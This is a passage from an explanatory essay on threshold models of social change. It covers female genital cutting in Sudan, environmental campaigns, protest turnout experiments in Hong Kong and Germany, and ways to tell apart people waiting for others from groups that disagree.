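One reply is that a community may not be a single marriage market, since a village could contain two separate circles of families, each with its own convention, and so have a middling rate overall. Efferson and colleagues anticipated this and surveyed 2,458 adults. In every community, some said their family would refuse a marriage because of the other family's cutting practice, and others said theirs would not. The researchers then extended the model to include separate marriage circles and families who didn't insist on a match, and it still predicted rates near zero or 100 per cent. They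 also measured how quickly 2,260 adults associated pictures of cut and uncut girls with good or bad words. Two conventions should have produced two clusters of attitudes, but the scores had a single peak.

The survey measured rates at a single point in time, so a community partway through a cascade would also have an intermediate rate. But 44 of 45 communities are unlikely to have been partway through one at the same time.

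A stronger reply comes from Efferson and colleagues' own later model, in which families with different preferences can follow their neighbours without all making the same choice. Suppose that 30 per cent of a community's families always cut, 30 per cent never do, and the rest do what most families do. The community's rate of cutting can settle at either 30 or 70 per cent. If the sizes of the fixed groups vary from place to place, the rates in 45 communities could look like a smooth slope even though many families were copying their neighbours. The Sudanese data are good evidence against a shared trap that every family would gladly leave, but they don't show that other families' choices are irrelevant. Efferson and colleagues said so too, and by 2020 they wrote that there was considerable evidence of conformity in families' decisions about cutting.

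The costs of not conforming may also go beyond marriage. Wander and Shell-Duncan (2020), in *Social norm coordination and readiness to change female genital cutting*, write that the coordination model attributes the persistence of cutting to high social costs for uncut women. Wider costs alone would not explain the missing jump, because a model in which everyone faced the same costs would still predict a jump.

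The 2015 study did not test any programme, as Efferson acknowledged in an interview with Dewedar, but it does raise a doubt about public declarations. According to the University of Zurich's account of the study, these declarations may only gather the families who already wanted to stop. In the village of 100, this would be like the campaign that reached the 30 easiest families and changed nobody else.

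A later study of more than 5,000 adults in nine rural Ethiopian communities raised similar doubts. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, the study found that support for cutting spread mainly through everyday contact with relatives and others, and that widespread community backing was largely absent. The researchers therefore questioned programmes that rely on mass coordination.

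Another approach is to address the disagreement directly. In *The Seduction of Applied Conformity*, Efferson, Vogt and Fehr describe four feature-length films made for an experiment in Sudan. All four told the story of an extended family, and in three the relatives also argued about cutting. One of these covered health, religion and femininity, another marriage prospects, and the third both. The researchers randomly assigned the films to groups of communities and measured the attitudes of 7,729 people. A week after the viewing, only the film with both sets of arguments had a clear effect, improving attitudes to uncut girls by about 0.11 on a scale from −2 to 2. This change is small, and the experiment did not measure whether fewer parents had their daughters cut. But the film did not require a village to agree on anything, and it presented the case for stopping as one local people were already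 making.

### When the same campaign helps, fails or backfires

*Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (Berger, Efferson and Vogt, 2021) applies the threshold model to habits that affect the environment. People's thresholds depend partly on how demanding a habit is. Switching off the lights in a public bathroom takes almost no effort, so most people will do it even if few others do. Taking an eight-hour train journey instead of a two-hour flight is much more demanding. Thresholds also depend on people's sense of fairness. Someone who dislikes being better off at others' expense has a lower threshold than someone who mainly dislikes being the only one making a sacrifice.

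In their illustrations, the tipping point is 10 per cent for switching off lights, 50 per cent for taking bottles to be recycled and 90 per cent for avoiding flights. A campaign that brought each habit to 30 per cent adoption would be enough for switching off lights to spread to everyone, but the other two habits would fade once the campaign ended.

Telling people how many others take part can reduce participation. Suppose 40 per cent of a café's customers bring their own cups, and the café puts up a sign saying so. Some customers who bring cups had thought that most others did too, and they stop. Some who don't bring cups had thought that hardly anyone did, and they start. If 25 per cent of all customers stop and 10 per cent start, participation falls to 25 per cent, and a sign with the new figure will disappoint still more people. If 10 per cent stop and 25 per cent start, participation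 rises to 55 per cent.

In a field study by Berger, information about the share of coffee sold in reusable mugs increased their use at a cafeteria where it was already fairly common and reduced it at another where it was rarer. A campaign that publishes a lower number than people expected gives reluctant people a reason to keep waiting. However, people tend to underestimate how much others do for the environment, so the number may more often be higher than they expected.

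A campaign can lower people's thresholds with money or persuasion. Payments may work only while they last and can weaken people's own motives for acting. Berger and colleagues cite studies in which combining payments with persuasion worked better than either alone, and they recommend the combination where most people are reluctant. They also warn against targeting students, whom researchers often recruit, because students tend to be easier to persuade than others.

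None of this helps much if one group rejects a behaviour because of who else has adopted it. Berger and colleagues expect that climate-friendly behaviour could spread among American Democrats and then stop, because it conflicts with how many Republicans see themselves. Ehret and colleagues suggest that such a campaign should first weaken the link between the behaviour and the group. During the Covid-19 pandemic, CNN tried this with an advertisement that said a mask was not a political statement before asking viewers to wear one. Ehret and colleagues knew of no evidence that it worked, and conservative Republicans already had little trust in CNN.

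Some programmes against female genital cutting offer families another rite of passage, so that a daughter can still take her place in the community. Families then have three options rather than two. There is little evidence yet on how well such substitutes reduce cutting, but a field experiment in Malawi found that giving people alternative practices could reduce early marriage and teenage pregnancy.

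## How to tell the two mechanisms apart

On a street of 100 shops, 30 owners start closing on Sundays. Another 30, who didn't want to be the only ones closed, soon follow. The last 40 stay open, and each would close only if 70 other shops did. These 40 owners may want a day of rest but fear losing regular customers to the shops that stay open. Or they may run cafés that earn most of their money on Sundays, and would rather the whole street stayed open. They would still close if 70 other shops did, because hardly anyone would come.

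Counting closed shops would not show which explanation is right, because under either one the number would rise from 30 to 60 and stop. Paying owners to close would not show it either. If the council paid ten of the last 40, the total would reach 70 and the other 30 would then close too, gladly under one explanation and reluctantly under the other.

The two explanations look alike because thresholds fully describe people's behavior when they have two options and respond only to how many others choose each. Two groups with opposite preferences therefore appeared in the Language Game as a threshold distribution with two spikes. From a complete record of participation, researchers could at best learn that distribution, not what anyone wanted. Similarly, the cutting rates alone in the survey of genital cutting in Sudan could rule out one threshold shared by every family, but not a mixture of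 thresholds. To learn more, researchers have to ask people what they want, offer them another option, or change something other than the number of participants.

### Five observations that help

| What to observe | If people are waiting | If subgroups disagree | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where growth stops** | At a gap in the thresholds, which can fall anywhere | At the edge of a subgroup | Members of a subgroup share a favourite outcome, so they tend to hold out together |
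| **What holdouts want** | The outcome others are acting for | A different outcome | Waiting comes from the risk of acting early, not from a different ranking of the outcomes |
| **News of high turnout** | Holdouts join once the number passes their thresholds | Few join unless the others share their goal or are sure to win | The news makes success more likely but does not change which success a person wants |
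| **Naming one goal, compared with raising the stakes** | Raising the stakes does more | Naming one goal does more | Higher stakes can justify a risk, while a single goal removes the choice between rivals |
| **Adding an alternative once one option leads** | Few people leave the leading option | Those who prefer the alternative leave together | People who only want company have no reason to move to an option with fewer supporters |

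The most direct way to tell is to ask holdouts what they want, but they may be afraid to say. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, therefore used a list experiment with students in Hong Kong. Some students saw a list of statements that included a politically sensitive one and reported only how many they agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones. The others reported a count for the same list without the sensitive statement, and answered that one directly. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of students who agree with the sensitive statement.

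Direct questions and the list method gave much the same answer for three of the four statements, including support for Hong Kong's independence. On the fourth, 22 per cent of students said openly that they supported violence in pursuit of political rights, but the list method put the figure 17 points higher. Direct questions alone would have missed almost half of these supporters. They may therefore be adequate for measuring support for a peaceful march but not for a riot.

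Researchers can also learn what people want from their choices if they remove the risk of acting alone. In the partisan-label experiment, players who turned down a guaranteed payment to switch were very unlikely to have been waiting for others to switch. The council could try this on the street by guaranteeing each owner's usual Sunday income if they closed. Owners who had been afraid of losing customers would accept, but café owners probably would too, since the guarantee also covers their reason for staying open. The test works only if the payment covers the risk without also compensating owners for giving up what they prefer, so it would be better to compensate them only for customers they lost to competitors.

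If a behaviour stops spreading at the boundary between subgroups, that is weaker evidence that they disagree. In Reich's model, a behaviour stops at the edge of a closed group because few ties cross that edge, even though everyone has the same preferences. Researchers can check for this by looking at places where the subgroups mix. If the behaviour still stops spreading between a bakery and the café next door, a lack of contact is unlikely to be the reason.

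News of high turnout can mislead in the opposite direction. On the shopping street, a report that 70 others had closed would lead the café owners to close too. The reported turnout should be large enough to reassure people who are waiting, but too small to make people who want something else give in. When there is more than one goal, researchers can hold the total number of supporters constant and vary how many support each goal. Workers who are afraid of striking alone should respond to the total, while those who disagree about the demand should respond to how it divides. Settling on one demand should move the workers who disagree more than raising the stakes would, as in the two-demand strike.

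The street could also offer owners Monday closing instead. Café owners would probably take it, leaving 60 shops closed on Sundays and 40 on Mondays. Owners who wanted Sundays off but feared losing customers would gain nothing by moving to a day when everyone else was open. The timing of the offer matters because Ishikawa and Fontanari's rival movements, when they all started at once, could split a population that cared only about a movement's size. If one option already has a clear lead, people who care only about size should stay with it.

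### Reading thresholds from the order of joining

A researcher who suspects that people are waiting for others to act can estimate how many others each person is waiting for. Granovetter suggested counting how many people acted before that person did. If a woman is the twelfth in her village to adopt birth control, her threshold is 11.

This method can find thresholds where there are none. Suppose ten neighbours would each buy solar panels when their roof needed replacing, whatever the others did, and each roof needs replacing in a different year. Counting how many neighbours bought before each one gives thresholds from 0 to 9, a small version of Granovetter's staircase crowd, even though nobody influenced anybody.

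Calculating thresholds from the order in which people join also gives only limits for people who do have thresholds. Someone who joins after 40 others may have been ready when there were ten but taken a while to act. Someone who never joins might have joined at slightly higher participation, or might have refused at any level. Granovetter called the procedure tautological, because thresholds calculated this way will always reproduce the order of joining. He proposed using them to learn how thresholds relate to characteristics such as education, and then predicting what would happen in places the researcher had not yet studied.

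David Dozier did this in a 1977 dissertation, which Granovetter describes. The data covered women in 23 rural Korean villages and recorded the month, if any, when each woman first used family planning between 1964 and 1973. Dozier used 18 villages to work out how women's characteristics predicted their thresholds. He then estimated the thresholds in the other five villages and ran the recursion to predict how many women would adopt. For comparison, he predicted adoption with an ordinary regression that did not use a threshold model.

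The threshold model did worse than ordinary regression when the women's characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds. Once they explained slightly more than half, it did much better, and many of its predictions were close to perfect. The poor results make sense because one wrong threshold can stop a cascade that should have continued. The good results call for more caution because the model may have been using information about the outcome. Researchers could not have measured some of the characteristics before the period began, and these were closely related to the thresholds they were supposed to predict. The test was also small, with only five villages.

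Another difficulty is that people respond to the participation they perceive, which may differ from what the records show. Granovetter noted that women who adopt family planning may keep it secret while they think few others have adopted it. The number of adopters may then reach many other women's thresholds without those women knowing. People can also be unable to tell similar levels of participation apart, so someone whose true threshold is 17 per cent but who can't distinguish 15 per cent from 20 will in practice join at 15.

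Margetts, John and colleagues (2013), in *Leadership without Leaders?*, avoided the problem of hidden participation by showing people a running count. They had 186 people play a game in a laboratory that resembled online fundraising. Players formed new groups of seven to ten in each round, and each player received ten tokens. Players read about a local cause and had about 50 seconds to contribute. If the group gave at least 60 per cent of its tokens, everyone in it received an extra payment. The researchers used each player's usual place in the order of contributions as that player's threshold.

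Just under half of the players never went first, and most of the others went first only once or twice. The most common median position was third, which in a typical group of eight means contributing after a quarter of the group had done so. Players who usually contributed early or late were fairly consistent, while many in the middle varied a lot from round to round. The typical standard deviation was 2.3 places for players whose average position was between fourth and sixth, compared with 1.7 for those who averaged earlier positions and 1.8 for those who averaged later ones.

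Some of that consistency follows from arithmetic, because someone who is nearly always first or last has little room to vary. Position also depends on how fast the other players are, so a person who was ready to start but clicked a second late would seem to have waited for someone. Still, the erratic players in the middle fit Macy and Evtushenko's idea that people near their thresholds are hard to predict.

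More extraverted players tended to contribute earlier, and more agreeable players later. Players with more cooperative values were no more likely to start, so generosity alone does not seem to explain who goes first. Players could earn the most by keeping their tokens while the others reached the target, so some who held back may have been hoping to benefit without contributing. The order of contributions would not distinguish them from players who held back for other reasons.

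### Estimating thresholds from choices

Researchers can estimate people's thresholds before anyone acts, by asking them to choose between imaginary options. Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani did this in two survey experiments, one with 296 people choosing between energy policies and one with 300 people choosing between messaging apps (*Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions*, 2024; published in a journal in March 2026).

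Each question offered three options, and participants could also choose none of them. The apps differed in features such as video calls and in the percentage of the participant's friends who already used them. The policies differed in features such as cost and in the percentage of peers who supported them. If someone accepts a basic app only when most of their friends use it, but accepts a better app even when fewer do, their choices show how much they value friends' use compared with features.

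Let R be a person's resistance, meaning how much worse an option is than the status quo if nobody else has chosen it. Let γ be how much more attractive it would become if everyone had. If each additional adopter adds the same amount, the person's threshold is:

threshold = R/γ

With R = 2 and γ = 5, the threshold is 40 per cent. If R rises to 6, the person will never adopt, because even universal adoption adds only 5. A person with a negative R will adopt even if no one else does.

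For messaging apps, 61 per cent of the estimated thresholds lay between these extremes, so other people's choices could make a difference. For energy policies, only 20 per cent did. On one of the policies, participants split into a large group who supported it whatever others chose and another who rejected it whatever others chose.

Granovetter considered his own threshold model to be of little interest, and in effect falsified, if all or most thresholds were 0 or 100 per cent, because most people would then be acting independently of one another. By that standard, a threshold model can explain something about the apps but not much about the energy policies. An advocate of such a policy would probably gain more by changing its cost or location than by publicising its popularity.

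Tanase and colleagues checked the method by leaving out one question at a time and predicting the answer from the rest. Their estimates predicted choices significantly better than random thresholds did. This is weak evidence for the method, because the estimates also included information about which features each person liked. The choices were also hypothetical, and participants saw only what percentage of others had adopted, not who they were.

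A further limitation in telling waiting from disagreement is that the formula treats the value of the status quo as fixed. This implies that anyone with a threshold between 0 and 100 per cent prefers everyone adopting to nobody adopting. But a café owner has a threshold for closing because Sunday trade becomes worthless as other shops close. Researchers using the method would record the same threshold and misread it as a growing liking for Sunday closing. They could avoid this by also asking people to choose between whole outcomes, such as a street entirely open and one entirely closed.

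Measured thresholds may still be useful for planning a campaign. The University of Zurich's *Why Some People Change Only When Enough Others Do* simulated campaigns in 18 real social networks, each beginning with a small cluster of people. The best strategy depended on what made people costly to recruit, but it always used the estimated thresholds. The paper presents this as a way to find people who need only a small push. However, the simulations drew their thresholds from the survey estimates, so they can't show whether real people would behave as the survey predicted.

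### Influence, shared circumstances and similar tastes

Suppose everyone in one department of a factory walks out within an hour. The workers may have followed one another. Their manager may have cut their pay that morning, giving them all the same reason to leave. Or the department may have attracted people who were already inclined to strike. The workers could have left in the same order in all three cases, but seeing others leave was necessary only in the first.

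Granovetter illustrated shared circumstances with Max Weber's example of people on a street who put up their umbrellas at the same time because it has started to rain. Granovetter added that some of them probably do look at what others are doing first. Similar tastes are just as misleading, since people tend to choose friends who resemble them. A study may find that people protest when their friends do, even if each of them would have done the same alone.

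Better data on friendships can't fully solve this, because researchers will never have measured every shared circumstance or taste. Studies of new communications technology have a related problem. Cantoni and colleagues mention studies in which the spread of a social network in Russia and of mobile phones in Africa increased protest. Both technologies would have let people learn how many others planned to come, but also where and when to gather, and perhaps how bad things were. The studies could not separate these effects.

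Randomly choosing who receives information about turnout removes much of the ambiguity. But the same information can have opposite effects on belief. If a group learns that 17 per cent of its members plan to protest, those who had guessed 5 per cent will raise their estimates, while those who had guessed 40 per cent will lower theirs. If both kinds of people respond to their new estimates, their reactions may cancel out. Researchers therefore need to ask for guesses first and analyse low and high guessers separately.

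Researchers can also randomise incentives to participate. In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2020), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues used indirect incentives to get some Hong Kong students to attend a protest, and varied how many students received them across groups defined by subject and year of study. The number of a student's classmates who had an incentive to go was therefore random and didn't depend on what the classmates had in common.

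### When news of a large turnout keeps people at home

Hong Kong's democracy movement held a march every 1 July, the anniversary of the territory's return to China. Cantoni and colleagues used the 2016 march to test directly how expectations affect turnout. In June, they asked students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to march and what share of the other students surveyed they thought planned to. About 17 per cent planned to march. The day before the march, the researchers gave this figure to a random two thirds of the students. Two weeks later, they asked everyone whether they had gone. The analysis covers 1,234 students.

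Among those whose guesses had been too low, the news raised the share of fellow participants they expected to march by about 4.5 percentage points and lowered their own turnout by 2.1 points. Among those whose guesses had been too high, it lowered that share by about 9.5 points and raised their own turnout by 6.4. Overall, each extra point of expected participation reduced a student's own chance of marching by about half a point.

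In a threshold model, news of a larger turnout should never make anyone less likely to participate. The Hong Kong students' decisions were what economists call strategic substitutes, meaning that one person's participation makes another's less likely. Where people behave this way, a rumour of a large crowd can't set off a cascade, because it discourages the people who would have to continue it.

Only about 37 students marched, though, based on the published percentages. Among the low guessers, 10 of the 288 who did not receive the news marched, compared with 8 of the 585 who did. Among the high guessers, 1 of the 113 who did not receive the news marched, compared with 18 of the 248 who did. The result for high guessers is hard to attribute to chance, but the result for low guessers is much less certain. Turnout was also self-reported, although the list experiment suggests that most students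 would have answered honestly about a peaceful march.

The researchers suggest three possible reasons for the effect, though the evidence for each is only suggestive. First, if a march needs a certain number of people to impress the government, those who expect it to reach that number may feel free to stay away. Second, students believed that a larger protest was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a crackdown. Third, joining a small protest may be a stronger signal of commitment. Students who marched after learning that fewer people planned to go had more strongly anti-authoritarian friends than other marchers did, which fits the third explanation.

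Cantoni and colleagues do not think all protests work like this. Hong Kong's government tolerated small protests, and the movement could try again the next year. Under a government that punishes any protest, a larger crowd reduces each person's risk. When people have only one chance to overthrow a dictator, they can't leave the work to others and join a later march. Granovetter's assumptions seem more plausible in those cases.

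*Free-Riding for Future* (Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert, 2021) found a similar effect for a German climate protest. The researchers recruited 1,510 people in the country's four largest cities two weeks before the protest and randomised the information they received about other participants' plans. Raising a person's estimate of participation by one point lowered that person's own chance of attending by 0.67 points. The University of Hamburg (2023) concluded that organisers should not exaggerate expected turnout, since some people are more likely to attend a medium-sized demonstration than a large one.

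The effect also appears in party politics. *Political Activists as Free-Riders* reports a nationwide experiment with people who canvassed for a major European party. When canvassers learned that more of their peers would take part than they had thought, they canvassed less themselves. In a separate survey, the motives of the party's supporters varied widely, so the average may hide some people who respond by canvassing more.

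Such differences were clear in two German cities where supporters of the right-wing party AfD and their left-wing opponents held rival demonstrations. Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022), in *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, obtained a high and a low turnout forecast for each side from informed sources (10,000 and 5,000 in Berlin, for example). Each of the 1,464 people in the sample saw one randomly chosen forecast for each side.

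The higher forecast for their own side made right-wing supporters about 6 percentage points less likely to say they would attend, and left-wing supporters about 6 points more likely. Combining the two sides would have shown almost no effect. These results are mainly about stated intentions, though photographs that participants in Berlin sent from the demonstrations supported the result for the left. Forecasts for the opposing side made no clear difference to either group.

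Hager and colleagues attribute the contrast to social motives. Left-wing supporters had closer ties to their movement, enjoyed its demonstrations more and could expect more approval from the rest of society. A bigger crowd may therefore have made the event more attractive to them, whereas right-wing supporters may have felt less need to attend if others were going. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not randomise people's ties or enjoyment.

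Free-riding makes it harder to use turnout news to tell waiting from disagreement. People who ignore the news, or stay home because of it, may still want what the marchers want. A forecast of low turnout can help identify free-riders, since it should bring them out but not people who want something else.

The Hong Kong news also gave only total turnout, although the democracy movement had fragmented since 2015, with some parties demanding self-determination. The survey let marchers say which of 28 groups they had marched with. Some students might have responded differently to news about the group they supported. The experiment could not test this, because it varied what people knew about turnout but not what they were marching for.

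### An experiment that crosses turnout with agreement

A union with many similar branches could vary both the number of demands and the turnout forecast. Suppose each branch has 100 workers who must choose between striking for higher pay, striking for shorter hours and continuing to work. In a random half of the branches, both demands remain open. In the others, the union picks one by a public coin toss and drops the other. Within each half, the union gives some branches a high turnout forecast and the rest a low one. Both forecasts should be genuine, like those in Hager and colleagues' experiment, and should give only the total number of strikers.

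The predictions below use the rules of the two-demand strike, in which workers win only if 60 of them strike for the same demand. Each number is how many workers strike for the more popular demand.

| | Only waiting | Only disagreement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demands open, low forecast** | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| **Both demands open, high forecast** | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| **One demand agreed, low forecast** | 0 | 100 | 0 |
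| **One demand agreed, high forecast** | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the "only waiting" column, everyone prefers the same demand but loses something if the strike fails. They all stay at work if the forecast is low and all strike if it is high. The coin toss makes no difference, because workers gain from winning this demand even if they would have preferred the other.

If disagreement is the only mechanism, half the workers favour each demand and a failed strike does them no harm. They have no reason to fear a low turnout, so they strike whatever turnout is forecast. When they can strike for either demand, they split 50 against 50 and lose. When the coin toss selects one demand, they all support it because they would rather win either demand than nothing.

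If workers disagree and also have something to lose, they win only when they have both an agreed demand and a high forecast. If both demands are still open, a high forecast may bring everyone out, but they still divide into two groups of 50. They might even stay at work if they foresee the split. If they agree on one demand but the forecast is low, they are too afraid to strike. Since a split strike can also empty the workplace, the union has to record what people are striking for as well as how many leave.

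Real branches would fall between these extremes, so the union would compare the sizes of the effects. If the forecast makes a large difference even when both demands are open, waiting is probably the main obstacle. If the coin toss makes a large difference even after a low forecast, the main obstacle is probably disagreement. If turnout is lower after the high forecast, some workers are probably free-riding, which neither mechanism predicts.

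The forecast should change workers' expectations but not their preferences. Two studies suggest that this is possible. In *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders*, Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) told people during a German national election how many had attended large demonstrations. This made the movement seem more effective to them but did not change their environmental attitudes or how they intended to vote. Bursztyn and colleagues found that Hong Kong students they had induced to protest were more likely to protest a year later, although the students' political beliefs and preferences had not changed. Workers' views about pay may be less settled than these political views, so the union should ask workers to rank the outcomes privately before and after the forecast.

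The effect of the coin toss is harder to isolate because workers who watch it together also see how many colleagues came to the meeting. This may do as much to reassure them about turnout as the result does to settle the demand. The branches where both demands remain open should therefore hold an equally public meeting and toss a coin over something unrelated, such as where to hold the next one. Afterwards, workers in every branch should say how many colleagues they expect to strike. If agreeing on a demand also raises the number they expect, some of its effect comes from making people less afraid to act.
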